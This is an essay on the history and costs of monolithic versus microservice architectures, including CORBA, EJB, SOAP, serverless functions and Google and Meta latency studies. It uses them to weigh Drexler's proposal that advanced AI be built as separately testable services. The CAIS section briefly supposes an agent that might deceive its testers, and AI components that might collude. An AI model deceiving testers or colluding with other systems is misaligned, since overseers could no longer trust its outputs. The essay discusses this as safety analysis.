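# Swings between monolithic and microservice software architectures, and what they suggest about AI systems

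## Monoliths, services and the question about AI

Software architecture is how a program is divided into parts and how those parts run together. Since the early 2010s, much of the debate about it has been over monoliths and microservices. A monolith is an application that a team builds, releases and runs as one unit. A microservice is a small program that runs on its own, has its own release schedule and communicates with other programs over a network. An application may consist of hundreds of microservices. Many companies split their large applications into services, and some later merged the services back together. *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (Nuthalapati, 2026) attributes this reversal to concerns about cost, complexity and performance.

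Advanced AI might similarly consist of many limited services that call on one another, or of one system that does everything. Some researchers think the first design looks safer because people can test and restrict each service. But it is hard to know in advance whether the services would stay separate under pressure to make the system faster and cheaper. Software is one of the few fields where builders have repeatedly divided and merged complicated systems under commercial pressure, so its history may offer some evidence.

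### One shop, built three ways

Take a small online shop with three jobs. The catalogue lists goods and prices, the cart holds what a customer means to buy, and payment charges the card.

Built as a monolith, the shop is one project that compiles into one program. The operating system runs it as a process, which is a running program with private memory that other programs ordinarily cannot touch. At checkout, the cart code gets the price of a kettle by calling a catalogue function. The processor jumps to that function's code in the same memory and comes back with the price. All three parts keep their records in one database. The advantage is that the checkout can lower the stock, close the cart and record the payment in a single transaction, so the database makes all three changes or none.

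The drawback of a monolith is that a change to one small part forces the team to rebuild and release the whole thing, as James Lewis and Martin Fowler point out in *Microservices* (2014), their essay setting out the newer style. Correcting a typo on the payment page means rebuilding and releasing the catalogue and cart too. If the catalogue gets busy before Christmas, the team also has to run more copies of the entire shop.

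In a modular monolith, the shop is still one program, released as a whole and run as one process, but its code is divided into modules. Each module has an interface, a stated list of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. The catalogue's interface might have just two entries, one that returns a price and one that reserves an item. Cart code may use only those two, and an automatic check at build time rejects any function that bypasses them. According to *Just Enough Microservices*, an O'Reilly book chapter by the consultant Sam Newman, teams tend to divide the code but not the database, which causes trouble if they later want to split the program. Some teams also divide the database along the same lines as the modules. The style has become popular enough that the 2025 edition of *Fundamentals of Software Architecture* (Richards and Ford) has a chapter on it, which the 2020 edition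 lacked.

As microservices, the shop becomes three programs in three processes, probably on different machines, each with its own database. The payment team can release a new version without changing the catalogue, and ten copies of the catalogue can run beside two copies of payment. But the cart code can no longer call a catalogue function directly, because that function is in another process's memory. It has to make a remote procedure call (RPC), a request to code in another process that is written to look like an ordinary function call. A library packs the item number into bytes and sends them over the network. The catalogue process unpacks them, looks up the price and sends it back the same way. Meanwhile, the cart waits for an answer that may arrive late or not at all.

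The shop also loses the single transaction. If the card charge succeeds and the stock reservation fails, the shop has taken money for a kettle it cannot send, and a programmer must already have written code to refund the customer. *Microservices* calls such repairs compensating operations, and notes that businesses often already tolerate some inconsistency so that they can respond quickly.

| | Monolith | Modular monolith | Microservices |
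|---|---|---|---|
| Written | One body of code; any part can use any other | Three modules that meet only at their interfaces | Three programs, possibly in different languages |
| Released | The whole shop at once | The whole shop at once | Each program on its own schedule |
| Run | One process, copied whole under load | One process, copied whole under load | At least three processes, each copied as needed |
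| Stored | One database | One database, sometimes divided by module | One database for each service |
| How the cart gets a price | Function call | Function call through the catalogue's interface | RPC |

### Two kinds of boundary

The middle column of that table is possible because "boundary" can mean two different things. A logical boundary divides the code as people write it, with a stated interface between the parts. A physical boundary divides the code as it runs, with the parts in separate processes or on separate machines. Microservices put both in the same place, and in the Google paper *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (2023), Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues criticize the style for conflating them.

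A modular monolith has logical boundaries but no physical ones. The reverse also happens, and it is worse. Suppose the shop runs as three processes, but the cart reads prices directly from the catalogue's database. Someone on the catalogue team renames a column and the cart stops working, so the two teams start releasing together to be safe. The O'Reilly chapter calls such a system a distributed monolith. It has the overhead of network calls and still has to be released all at once.

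Boundaries can also nest. *How modular can your monolith go?* (2024) points out that a service can contain several modules belonging to different teams, so the shop might keep the catalogue and the cart as separate modules in one process and put payment in another. Even the simplest monolith has some physical boundaries, since its pages appear in a browser on the customer's computer and its database usually runs on its own machine. The disagreement is about how many more to add, and where.

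Annett (2014), in *What Is a Monolith (Monoliths vs. Microservices)?*, argued that people quarrelling over monoliths were often talking about different things. They might mean a single codebase that compiles into a single product, a single release in which every machine gets the new version at the same time, or a single process that does all the work. A system can be a monolith in one of these senses but not another. The shop could have three processes and still send every change to all of them at once, or it could have one process and run last week's version for customers in France and this week's for customers in Japan. A system released as a single unit can also be released often. InfoQ (2014), reporting on Annett's argument, mentioned that the marketplace Etsy claimed to deploy its monolith more than 50 times a day.

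A company that says it has "gone back to a monolith" may have merged its code repositories, its releases or its running processes. Only merging the processes removes the network calls, so a reader who wants to know whether speed or cost drove the change has to find out which of these the company merged.

### Drexler's proposal

The AI version of the question comes from K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large and growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task for a person or another service. Drexler named this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He contrasted it with earlier studies of superintelligence, which he said usually imagined a single agent with something like a mind, pursuing goals and perhaps rewriting itself to pursue them better.

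Drexler's argument starts with AI research and development, which is itself a collection of tasks, such as choosing a network design, preparing training data, testing the result and collecting complaints from users. If AI can take over human tasks in general, it can take over these too, a few at a time, until a pool of services can build new services on request. Drexler holds that this ability already amounts to general intelligence, although no single component has it. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), his slides from a workshop in Puerto Rico, makes the point with a pun on AGI (artificial general intelligence), saying that the "C" in CAIS provides the "G". Improvement happens in the development process, so no product has to rewrite itself.

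One of Drexler's examples looks much like the shop. A self-driving car that takes spoken directions needs to recognise speech, work out what the passenger means, see the road and plan a route. Developers build separate components for these jobs and combine them. Drexler expected much larger systems to follow the same pattern, with an architecture "neither atomized nor monolithic". He openly took the pattern from software engineering. He thought modularity, and the separation of what a part does from how it does it, were general enough principles to apply to superintelligent services too. Since he treated modern software services as a model of how such systems evolve, it seems fair to check how software services have actually evolved.

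CAIS is "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", according to the slides. Its forecast is that developers already build AI this way and will continue to, and its advice is that they should. Drexler thought it fortunate that the two agreed, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the way development is already heading. Evidence that AI systems tend to merge would count against the forecast. The advice could still be good, but developers would then have to go against the trend to follow it.

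### Why division looked safer, and what might undo it

Drexler argues that dividing a system makes it safer because developers can test, restrict and check its parts in ways they cannot easily apply to a single agent. They can test a part by itself. For example, a component that predicts whether people would approve of a plan is easier to judge alone than inside a larger agent whose own goals might give it a reason to deceive its testers. Developers can also restrict a part, even if nobody understands its neural network, by limiting the information it receives, the size of its model and what it retains between jobs. Finally, they can have one service propose a design and another, developed separately, look for faults. The differences between the two services make collusion harder.

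Limiting a service to a narrow task can help keep it safe. A translation service takes in text, returns a translation and is done. It may need deep knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, but it has little use for long-term plans. Drexler did not claim that narrow tasks guarantee safety. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and a collection of services able to build anything could also build a dangerous agent.

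These safeguards depend on different kinds of boundary. To test a part, a developer mostly needs an interface for entering questions and reading answers, which a logical boundary provides. Limiting memory and information, or making a critic really independent, requires the parts to run separately and, for neural networks, probably to be trained separately too.

A design that passes work from a proposer to a critic and back needs at least three runs of a model where a single system might use one, so a competitor who leaves out the critic will get answers sooner and pay less. *Reframing Superintelligence* acknowledges a related criticism, that a collection of differentiated systems could be expensive to develop.

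The deeper threat comes from end-to-end training, in which one model learns a whole task from raw input to final result and replaces a chain of separately built components. In the car, camera images would go in and steering commands would come out, with no vision component in between to test. Drexler said that if such training scaled up to very broad abilities, with low development costs and good results, advanced AI might lack the separate, testable parts on which his safeguards depend. When the shop's three processes are merged into one, their interfaces can survive in the code, but a network that learned the whole job at once need not contain anything that corresponds to them.

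He did not expect this. Driving and witty conversation call for different inputs and different measures of success, and in 2019 learning carried over poorly even between similar video games. He concluded that specialised parts would be more efficient, so cost and safety would both favour them. Large language models have weakened that reasoning, because a single trained model can now translate, write programs and hold a conversation. It is now unclear whether specialised parts or a single system would cost less, and this is the main question to examine in the software record.

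### What the software record could show

Software history contains many cases in which a team had a working divided system, came under pressure, and either kept the division or gave it up. We cannot predict from them how neural networks will develop.

When Ghemawat and colleagues surveyed infrastructure teams inside Google, most developers gave one of four reasons for splitting an application: the parts can scale separately, a crash stays in one part, a network interface keeps the code from getting tangled, and each part can have its own release schedule. Their paper also lists drawbacks. Packing and sending data takes time. Different versions of services interact in ways that are hard to reason about, and the team has to maintain several programs instead of one. Interfaces become difficult to change once other services rely on them, and a change that affects several services needs a careful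 sequence of releases.

Performance is on both lists because scaling services separately uses machines more efficiently, while network calls between services waste capacity. Which effect is larger must depend on the workload. The four reasons don't include protection against intruders, although operating systems have kept programs apart for this reason for decades. It is also the reason most similar to Drexler's.

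A force that divides systems counts as lasting here if teams keep the division, despite its drawbacks, after merging has become easy. Divisions that teams made because everyone else was making them should disappear without much loss. If the surviving divisions turn out to be mostly those that guard against break-ins or serious failures, then AI systems may stay divided where somebody bears the consequences of a failure, and merge elsewhere. If teams usually merge the processes but keep the boundaries in the code, the prospects for AI depend on whether a merged model can have anything like those boundaries inside it. Much also depends on how large the overhead of a division is relative to the task. A millisecond of network delay is a large addition to a price lookup that takes a microsecond, but nobody would notice it in a job that runs for a minute.

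## From CORBA to serverless functions: successive waves of splitting

Since about 1990, programmers have spread applications across several machines using distributed objects, then web services, then microservices and serverless functions. For most of that period, those who gave up on one divided design moved to another rather than merging the parts back into a single program.

### Objects that could be anywhere

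In the early 1990s a company might keep its stock records in a C program on a Unix machine and take orders on PCs running Windows. Henning's *The Rise and Fall of CORBA* (2006) called getting such programs to communicate a nightmare. Programmers either wrote the whole network protocol themselves or left the programs unconnected.

The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium of software vendors and their customers, tried to solve this with the Common Object Request Broker Architecture (CORBA). An object combines data with the functions that work on it. In the online shop, a kettle could be an object with a function that returns its price. Under CORBA, a programmer describes the object's functions in an interface definition language, which is not tied to any one programming language. A tool reads the description and generates a stand-in for the kettle object on the cart's side. When the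 cart calls the price function, the stand-in packs up the request as in any RPC, and a program called a request broker finds the real kettle object and passes the request on. The cart's programmer writes the same line of code whether the kettle object is in the same process or on a machine in another country.

Microsoft's rival system, the Distributed Component Object Model (DCOM), used the same idea but worked only on Windows. According to Henning, Microsoft dropped it after several failed attempts to make it scale.

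The plan was attractive because it would let a team write the application first and decide later which objects should share a machine. If two objects exchanged many messages, the team would put them on the same machine. Splitting or merging the application would mean changing settings, with almost no rewriting.

### Why a remote call is more than a slow local one

Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) at Sun Microsystems argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* that the plan could not work, because local and remote calls differ in four ways that no library could safely hide.

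**Latency.** A remote call then took between 10,000 and 100,000 times as long as a local one. The researchers considered this the most obvious difference but the least fundamental, since faster hardware and better tools might reduce its effects. Latency still affects how people should design interfaces. Fowler (2014), in *Microservices and the First Law of Distributed Objects*, gives the example of a program that needs 100 product prices. It can make 100 local calls, but over a network it should make one call that asks for all 100. A team that moves the catalogue to another machine therefore has to redesign the catalogue's interface too.

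**Memory access.** Programs often pass each other a pointer, which is the address of some data in memory. An address in the cart's memory is useless to a process on another machine. A system could hide this limitation only by controlling all memory access, and programmers would then have to give up ordinary pointers.

Splitting a program into services introduces partial failure. Suppose the cart service sends the payment service a request to charge a card and gets no reply. The payment service may have crashed before or after charging the card, or the network may have lost the reply. The cart service can't distinguish these cases. This doesn't happen inside one process, because a crash stops both the caller and the code it called.

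**Concurrency.** Requests from different machines arrive at the same time and in no fixed order, and no single operating system coordinates them.

Waldo and colleagues illustrate partial failure with a story about a queue of jobs. A programmer's application keeps crashing when the queue is slow to respond, so he makes it retry until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs now run more than once. The queue's vendor can't remove the duplicates because the standard interface has no place for a number identifying each job. The interface has to change, because better code on either side would not fix the problem.

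Designers who want one kind of interface for everything therefore have two bad options. If they treat every call as local, network failures cause crashes nobody has planned for. If they treat every call as remote, even the simplest function inside a single program has to handle failures that will never happen to it.

Sun had already run something close to this experiment. Its Network File System (NFS) let programs open files on another machine through the same interface they used for a local disk. Administrators could set it to report network failures to programs, which were not written to expect them and sometimes corrupted their files. They could also set it to wait until the server came back, but then one crashed server froze many workstations. By 1994 nearly everyone had chosen to wait. Yet Waldo and colleagues also described NFS as arguably the most successful distributed application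 so far. Evidently, treating remote files as local can be useful even when network failures still disrupt programs, at least for a modest number of machines with an administrator nearby.

Waldo and his co-authors made a partial exception for separate processes on one machine, because a single operating system manages them and can tell when one has failed. In a reprint of the note (Waldo et al., 1997), they suggested that such processes might be a good way to enforce modularity, since the communication delay is tolerable and neither process can bypass the interface.

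### Two explanations of CORBA's decline

Waldo and colleagues had warned that systems which ignored these differences would fail. CORBA did decline, but Henning attributes this to other causes. He knew CORBA well, having served on the OMG's architecture board and built CORBA software. He also had a commercial interest in the subject, because by 2006 he was chief scientist at ZeroC, which made a competing product.

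His first technical complaint is that CORBA was too complex. One central part needed more than 200 lines of interface definitions for work that about 30 could do, and the rules for using CORBA from C++ made memory errors easy to make. CORBA also sent its traffic unencrypted and required companies to open a port in the firewall for each service. The worst problem for a growing business was that CORBA had no workable way to introduce a new version of an interface gradually. A change generally forced a company to replace every part of the deployed application at once, which removes one of the main reasons for dividing it.

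The early standard had also failed at its basic job of letting products from different vendors communicate. Chappell (1998) pointed out in *The Trouble With CORBA* that the first specification, completed in 1991, did not define a protocol for request brokers to use with one another.

Henning thought these faults were symptoms of how the OMG worked. Many members voted on specifications they barely understood. Vendors agreed to build things they knew to be flawed, because refusing might cost them customers. When companies submitted competing drafts, they usually compromised by merging them and keeping everyone's features. Nobody had to produce a working implementation before a vote, and some of the resulting standards turned out to be impossible to implement.

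This explains CORBA's bloated interfaces well, but it explains less about DCOM, which failed even though a single company controlled it. Nothing on Henning's list is a reason to put a divided application back into one process. The customers in his account left for other distributed technologies, and CORBA survived inside company networks and in real-time and embedded systems, where its use was still growing in 2006.

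### Enterprise JavaBeans and an early retreat

Enterprise JavaBeans (EJB), a standard for business software written in Java, was one of the technologies that drew customers away. A "bean" is a component that runs inside an application server. The server handles transactions and security, so the programmer can focus on rules such as how to calculate a discount.

In version 1.1 of the standard, a bean had only a remote interface, according to Oracle's *Sun Java System Application Server 9.1 Upgrade and Migration Guide*. Even to get a price from the catalogue bean in the same server, the cart bean had to use an interface designed for calls across a network. The packing and unpacking of data added significant overhead, according to Oracle's *Sun Java System Application Server Enterprise Edition 8.1 2005Q2 Performance Tuning Guide*. Schmid (2003), in *On the Use of Enterprise Java Beans 2.0 Local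 Interfaces*, wrote that the overhead between neighbouring beans was often a severe problem.

Version 2.0 added local interfaces, which let neighbouring beans call each other directly and pass references to objects in shared memory. Schmid found these harder to use than they sounded, because beans meant to stay inside a cluster often had callers outside it as well. The team then had to give those beans both kinds of interface or make the cluster much larger, so gaining speed often made the program more complicated.

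EJB is probably the first clear consolidation in this history, though an odd one, because the beans already ran together and only the calls between them changed. Programmers now had to know which calls were local and which were remote, as Waldo and colleagues had recommended. A reduced version of the standard, EJB 3.1 Lite, later left out remote interfaces.

### Web services and the bus

EJB worked only with Java. The Web had meanwhile given every company a common way to send text between machines, and in late 1999 Microsoft and a smaller firm, DevelopMentor, used it for remote procedure calls. Their protocol, SOAP, formats a request as XML, a text format in which labels in angle brackets mark each piece of data. The request then travels through port 80, the opening in the firewall that web pages use. Henning considered this a major reason for SOAP's success. He also thought it naive, because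 sending everything through a port that was already open gets around the security department without making anyone safer.

Web services became the usual technology for service-oriented architecture (SOA), in which a company builds its software as services that other programs call through published interfaces. These services were typically larger than CORBA's objects. A service might accept a whole order, for example, while a CORBA object might return one price. *Microservices* notes that the term SOA covered many contradictory forms.

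Many companies connected their services through an enterprise service bus, a central product that carried and processed messages between them. In the shop, the cart would send an order to the bus, which would convert it to the format the warehouse expected, apply a rule about which orders need a fraud check, and forward it. The teams that owned the services did not have to make them work with each other directly, but they also could not easily see or change the business rules in the bus.

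Web services standards multiplied too, under the collective name WS-\*. In *Corba and so on*, Bray (2006) passed on a joke that WS-\* was becoming CORBA "with angle brackets to make it slower". Henning expected web services to repeat CORBA's history because industry committees were producing them in much the same way.

CORBA and SOAP left the standard Java toolkit together. OpenJDK's *JEP 320* (2017) proposed removing CORBA and the Java EE modules from Java 11, and OpenJDK's list of what was removed includes the main SOAP library. TechCentral.ie reported Oracle as saying that there was no longer significant interest in writing modern Java applications with CORBA. Oracle's reasons for removing the other modules were that they were awkward to maintain in two editions of Java and that developers could get them elsewhere. The removal is therefore good evidence that CORBA had declined, but weaker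 evidence that SOAP had.

### Amazon's manifesto and the name "microservices"

Amazon started to divide its software before SOAP existed. An employee who joined in 1998 recalled in *Communications of the ACM* that the company then sold only books, from one American website, using a monolithic C program on five servers. Amazon's *Distributed Computing Manifesto* (1998) set out its engineers' plan for a system that could handle ten times as many orders.

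Most of the problems the engineers described involved data. Applications read and wrote the database tables directly, so changing a table meant changing the applications too, even when they did nothing new. The engineers admitted that Perl scripts, which also used the database, had multiplied until they largely ran the business. The engineers proposed that applications stop accessing the database directly and instead call a service through an interface that hid how the service stored its data.

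They also wanted each order to travel from one processing step to the next as a message containing everything the next step needed, instead of sitting in a central table while different programs worked on it. If charging credit cards became a bottleneck, Amazon could add machines for that step alone. Some steps could continue while a database was down.

The engineers were frank about the disadvantages. When a customer changes the delivery address, a central database needs only one update, which everyone sees. In the new design, a message about the change would have to catch up with the order. Finding out where an order was would also be harder. They concluded that getting the initial design right mattered much more than in a monolithic system.

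The document proposed three layers (presentation, business logic and data), deliberately left the technology open, and said nothing about making services small, so people should be careful about treating it as an origin of microservices, as they now often do. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, published it only in 2022, so outsiders can't have copied the approach from the text before then. In his introduction, *The Distributed Computing Manifesto* (All Things Distributed, 2022), he says that Amazon moved from a monolith to SOA, then to microservices, and then to microservices on a shared platform, and that the shared databases were the bottleneck that prompted these changes.

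The term "microservices" came later, from a group of software architects who discussed it at a workshop near Venice in May 2011 and settled on it a year later. Between those dates, Chris Richardson gave a talk in Kiev in which he recommended dividing applications into independently deployable services. According to *10 years of 'microservices'* (2022), he called this a "modular, polyglot" architecture. Netflix was calling its own version fine-grained SOA. Lewis and Fowler gave the practice a common description in a 2014 essay and did not claim it was new.

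A call between microservices is usually a plain web request or a message sent through a simple queue. Lewis and Fowler summed up the difference from the service bus as "smart endpoints and dumb pipes", meaning that the network only delivers messages and the services hold all the business rules. Teams also expected calls to fail. Netflix shut down services, and even whole data centres, during the working day to check that the rest of the system would keep running.

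Fowler did not think microservices broke his "first law" of distributed objects, which was not to distribute objects, because none of the advocates he had talked to wanted to pretend that remote calls were local. But he still preferred a monolith by default, because he suspected that small services merely push complexity into the connections between them, where it is harder to find. *Microservices and the First Law of Distributed Objects* (Calcado, 2017) compares services separated by a network to colleagues on different continents, who can still work together but can't talk as easily and have to follow a protocol.

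### Functions on demand

A microservice occupies a machine even when nobody is using it, and somebody has to maintain that machine. Serverless functions, which Amazon popularized with Lambda from late 2014, remove both burdens. A developer uploads code and names the event that should start it, such as a web request or a photo being saved to storage. The cloud provider runs the code when the event occurs and bills for the time it takes.

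Suppose the shop uses one function to shrink product photographs and another to check them for errors. When a photograph arrives, the provider looks for a running copy of the first function. If there is none, it starts one, which adds a delay called a cold start. The provider may discard that copy at any time afterwards, so the first function has to save the smaller photograph in outside storage, and the second has to fetch it. An orchestration service often decides which function runs next. In a monolith, the first step would leave the photograph in memory for the second.

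Serverless functions suit occasional work and sudden bursts much better than long chains of small steps, because each step adds charges and data transfers. A team at Amazon's Prime Video later merged one such chain into a single process.

Serverless functions have not displaced services that run continuously. SlashData's *State of Cloud Native Development* (2025) reports that between 20% and 23% of backend developers surveyed that June and July had used cloud functions or a serverless architecture in the previous 12 months, down from a little over a quarter in 2020. The fall may not be real, because SlashData has since widened its definition of a backend developer to include many people who mainly support web applications. It attributes a sharp drop in container use to the same change. These figures suggest that serverless entered 2026 as an established tool for a minority of developers,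 with no sign of rapid growth.

### Is it a cycle?

| Design | What came next | Did the parts merge? |
|---|---|---|
| CORBA and DCOM | EJB and SOAP web services | No, they communicated in a different way |
| EJB with remote interfaces only | EJB with local interfaces | They already ran together, but their calls became direct |
| SOAP and the service bus | Microservices using plain web requests | No, the parts often became smaller |
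| Microservices | Still in wide use | In some companies |
| Serverless functions | Still in use alongside services | In some cases |

Waldo and colleagues described a different cycle. About every ten years, they wrote, language designers notice that distributed applications are still rare, blame the programming model, and invent a new one that matches the current fashion. The models were based on messages in the 1970s, procedure calls in the 1980s and objects in the 1990s. XML documents in the 2000s and web requests in the 2010s continue the list. The result has changed since 1994, when each round seemed to leave the share of distributed applications about where it had been. In SlashData's survey, 46% of backend developers were using microservices.

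Until the mid-2010s, software moved mostly towards more division, and merging on any scale is recent. Software hasn't always swung back, which weakens the simple argument that divided AI systems will merge because it always does. Whether it swings back seems to depend on how much of a burden the division is at the time, and several inventions that outlived the designs they came from have reduced that burden.

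Interface languages are the oldest of these. Hardly anyone starts a new project in CORBA, but programmers still use tools such as Google's Protocol Buffers to describe a service in a neutral language and generate the code for calling it. Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, made it much easier to start 50 small programs on whatever machines were free. Tracing attaches an identifier to each request so that engineers can follow it from service to service. Amazon's engineers had proposed something similar in 1998, with processing steps recording an order's progress in a central database. Payment interfaces now commonly use the identifying number that was missing from the queue in Waldo's story, so that a retry doesn't charge a card twice.

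The original idea of the 1990s has also come back. In the system that Ghemawat and colleagues built at Google, programmers again write one program made of components, and software decides which of them share a process. Calls become remote only when necessary. Ghemawat and colleagues acknowledge that CORBA and DCOM used a similar programming model. Their main improvement is that all the components in a release run the same version, which avoids the upgrade problem that hurt CORBA. But they concede that developers still have to remember that a component may fail or respond slowly.

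## What it costs to cross a service boundary

In the monolithic shop, the cart gets the price of a kettle through a local function call, which adds only a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to the work of finding the price. If the cart and the catalogue are separate services, the request between them usually adds at least a few hundred thousand nanoseconds.

### The stages of a remote call

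Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls*, timed the calls between Google's internal services, including those behind Search, Gmail and YouTube. They used 722 billion samples from a single day, along with almost two years of half-hourly records. In the shop, the nine stages they measured would look like this:

1. The cart's program puts the request in a queue until the processor and the network are free.
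2. A library encodes the request as a string of bytes, and may compress and encrypt it.
3. The bytes travel across the network.
4. The request waits in a queue on the catalogue's machine until the program there is free to decrypt and decode it.
5. The catalogue's function runs and finds the price.
6. The reply waits in another queue for the network.
7. A library encodes the reply.
8. The reply travels back.
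9. The reply waits in a last queue until the cart's program picks it up.

A local call involves only the fifth stage. The researchers call the time spent on the other eight the "RPC latency tax".

A study of about 10,000 functions that Google's services call remotely found that, for half of them, the median call spends less than 0.4 milliseconds on encoding and network travel together, and less than 0.36 milliseconds in queues. A remote call therefore takes very roughly 100,000 times as long as a local one, which is the top of the range Waldo and colleagues gave in 1994. Networks and processors have both become much faster since then.

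Distance can add far more delay. *ServiceRouter* (Saokar, Demetriou and colleagues, 2023) reports that 90% of requests at Meta finished within 12 milliseconds when the server was in the same region. The figure rose to 83 milliseconds for a neighbouring region, 201 for elsewhere on the continent and 262 for the rest of the world. These times include the time the server spent processing the request. For one of Google's databases, Seemakhupt and colleagues found that most of the network delay between distant sites was the time a signal takes to travel, which better software can't reduce.

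### When one page needs many calls

Delays add up when each call needs the answer to the one before. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) describes a service that must get an authentication token from one service before it can use another. Suppose the shop checks a customer's login, then fetches the cart, then fetches the prices. If each crossing adds half a millisecond, the three add 1.5 milliseconds, and a chain of 20 would add 10 milliseconds.

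If the calls don't depend on each other, the shop can make them all at once and wait only for the slowest. This is usually much faster, but it makes the page sensitive to rare delays. Engineers refer to the delay of the slowest calls as tail latency, and often measure it at the 99th percentile, the time that only 1% of calls exceed.

Suppose a page needs *n* price lookups. Each has a 0.99 chance of finishing within its 99th percentile, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99^*n*. The chance that at least one is slow is

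1 − 0.99^*n*

If one catalogue lookup in a hundred is slow, a page that makes 10 lookups has about a 10% chance of being slow, and a page that makes 100 has about a 63% chance. To keep slow pages to one in a hundred when each page makes 100 lookups, the catalogue could be slow only about once in 10,000 lookups.

The formula assumes that slow calls happen independently. In practice, an overloaded machine or a congested link slows many calls at once, so the delays affect fewer pages than the formula predicts.

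In practice, *n* varies widely. Meta had 18,500 active services in December 2022, although more than half came from two internal platforms, one of which registers every machine-learning model as a separate service. Huye and colleagues studied the requests that follow when somebody opens the notifications tab in one of Meta's apps. The median request was only four levels deep but made 472 calls at its widest level. If all 472 ran at once, the formula would give a 99% chance of at least one slow call. For requests that manage advertisements, the median width was one call.

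Huye and colleagues attribute the wide requests partly to sharding, the spreading of one large collection of data over many machines. Merging Meta's services would not put that data on one machine, so a monolith would still have to make many of the same calls. Merging services shortens the chains of calls between them, but it may do little to reduce the calls that sharding requires.

For half of the functions in Google's study, the slowest 1% of calls took at least 225 milliseconds. One way to reduce such delays is to send the same request to two servers, use whichever answer arrives first and cancel the other request. Seemakhupt and colleagues suspect that this practice explains most of the cancelled calls they saw. Cancellations made up 45% of all failed calls and 55% of the processor time that failed calls wasted, so Google seems to be using extra computing to shorten delays.

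### Google's experiment with a demonstration shop

Ghemawat and colleagues measured what one application would gain from removing its service boundaries. They used Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop made of eleven microservices in several programming languages, and first rewrote all the services in Go to make the comparison fair. A load generator then sent 10,000 requests a second to each version, which could add or remove copies of its parts as needed.

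| Version | Processor cores | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven services with standard tools | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Eleven separate components with a leaner protocol | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| All eleven components in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The single process needed about a ninth of the cores and answered 14 times as fast. But the leaner protocol accounted for 50 of the 69 cores saved, with all the components still running separately. Merging the processes saved the other 19.

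The protocol was leaner partly because it left out the labels that normally identify each piece of data in a message. Both sides could do without them because they always ran the same version of the program and so already agreed on the order of the data. Much of the saving therefore came from giving up independent releases. The protocol also used a simpler way of carrying messages than the standard one, and the published figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

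Merging the processes produced the larger relative speedup. It made the application seven times as fast as the version with the leaner protocol, although it accounted for less than half of the total time saved (2.28 of 5.09 milliseconds).

Each request used 7.8 milliseconds of processor time in the standard version and 0.9 in the single process, calculated by dividing the number of cores by the requests per second. Nearly nine-tenths of the computing in the standard version therefore went on communication. That proportion is extreme, and it suggests that the demonstration shop does very little work between calls. A shop that ranked search results or checked orders for fraud would spend more time on that work and gain proportionally less from merging its services into one process. The test also covered only one application, and the people who ran it had built the competing system.

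### Overhead across Google's services

Remote calls appear to add much less overhead across Google as a whole. Seemakhupt and colleagues found that overhead made up 2.0% of a call's duration on average, about half of it on the network. Remote calls used 7.1% of all processor cycles, including 3.1% for compression, 1.7% for networking and 1.2% for encoding. *Remote Procedure Calls*, a set of lecture slides (Zhuo, 2025), cites an older estimate of about 10%.

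The size of the services explains much of the contrast with Online Boutique. Seemakhupt and colleagues say that Google's applications are closer to service-oriented architecture than to microservices, because their teams have not split them into the smallest possible services. A single call may run a large database query. For 90% of the functions, the median call takes at least 10.7 milliseconds, so half a millisecond of overhead makes little difference.

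The 2.0% figure understates the overhead of splitting software into services. When a service makes further calls, the researchers count the whole duration of those calls, including their overhead, as the first service's own work. The average also hides wide variation. The slowest 1,000 functions receive just 1.1% of calls but take up 89% of the total time. Across functions, the median share of time taken by overhead is 8.6%. Among the tenth of functions with the most overhead, it takes 38% of a median call and 96% of a call at the 90th percentile.

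Which stage makes a call slow depends on what the service does. The researchers took slow calls, replaced the time for one stage with its median value, and counted how many calls would no longer be slow. For a service that runs machine-learning models, a median computing time would have fixed 68% of the slow calls, and no other stage would have fixed much more than 1%. For a store that keeps small pieces of data in memory, a median computing time would have fixed under 5%, while a median time for handling the reply would have fixed 15%.

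A team would therefore have little reason to remove a boundary around a trained model just for speed, provided the boundary doesn't make the model run more often. The models in Google's study usually answered within a few milliseconds, whereas a large language model can run for many seconds.

### Controlled comparisons

For *Monolithic vs. Microservice Architecture*, Blinowski, Ojdowska and Przybyłek (2022) built an application with two functions. One looked up a city's name and population. The other searched for a short route through 10,000 random points, which took far more computing. They wrote monolithic and microservice versions in both Java and C#.

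On one machine, the monolith handled 1.37 times as many city lookups as the microservices in Java, and more than twice as many in C#. It handled only slightly more route searches, because computing a route took much longer than passing the request along.

The researchers then moved the application to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where they could give it larger machines or run more copies. The monolith performed better than the microservices on configurations that cost about the same, but the microservices reached the highest throughput overall, running on several powerful machines. Extra copies helped the route search most, raising its throughput by up to 148% in one step, while city lookups never gained more than 9%. Adding copies eventually slowed both, because distributing the requests added more work than the new machines saved.

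This helps services under heavy load, but the advantage doesn't come entirely from dividing the application. The researchers compared many copies of a service with a single copy of the monolith, and a team can run several copies of a monolith too. The test also favored microservices because the two services never called each other and only one ran at a time.

*Stepwise Migration of a Monolith to a Microservices Architecture* (2022) uses a more realistic application, a working digital archive of a book's text fragments and editions. Faustino, Gonçalves and colleagues turned the archive into a modular monolith and then into microservices, and measured the same four tasks each time. The table gives average response times with 720 fragments in the database.

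| Task | Monolith | Modular monolith | Microservices |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all sources | 61 ms | 629 ms | 4,317 ms |
| List all fragments | 350 ms | 1,095 ms | 5,715 ms |
| View one interpretation | 25 ms | 37 ms | 140 ms |
| Order fragments by similarity and other criteria | 3,801 ms | 12,295 ms | 11,444 ms |

Across all the tests, including a second set with 100 fragments, the microservices took 201% to 6,977% longer than the monolith. Everything ran on one machine with a single simulated user, so the microservices weren't slowed by data travelling long distances, and there was no heavy load that might have favoured them.

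Listing the sources became 70 times slower even though the team had combined many small calls between services into one large call, as is usually advised for remote interfaces. That call was slow because it carried the details of all 754 sources, and encoding and decoding them took 82% of the response time.

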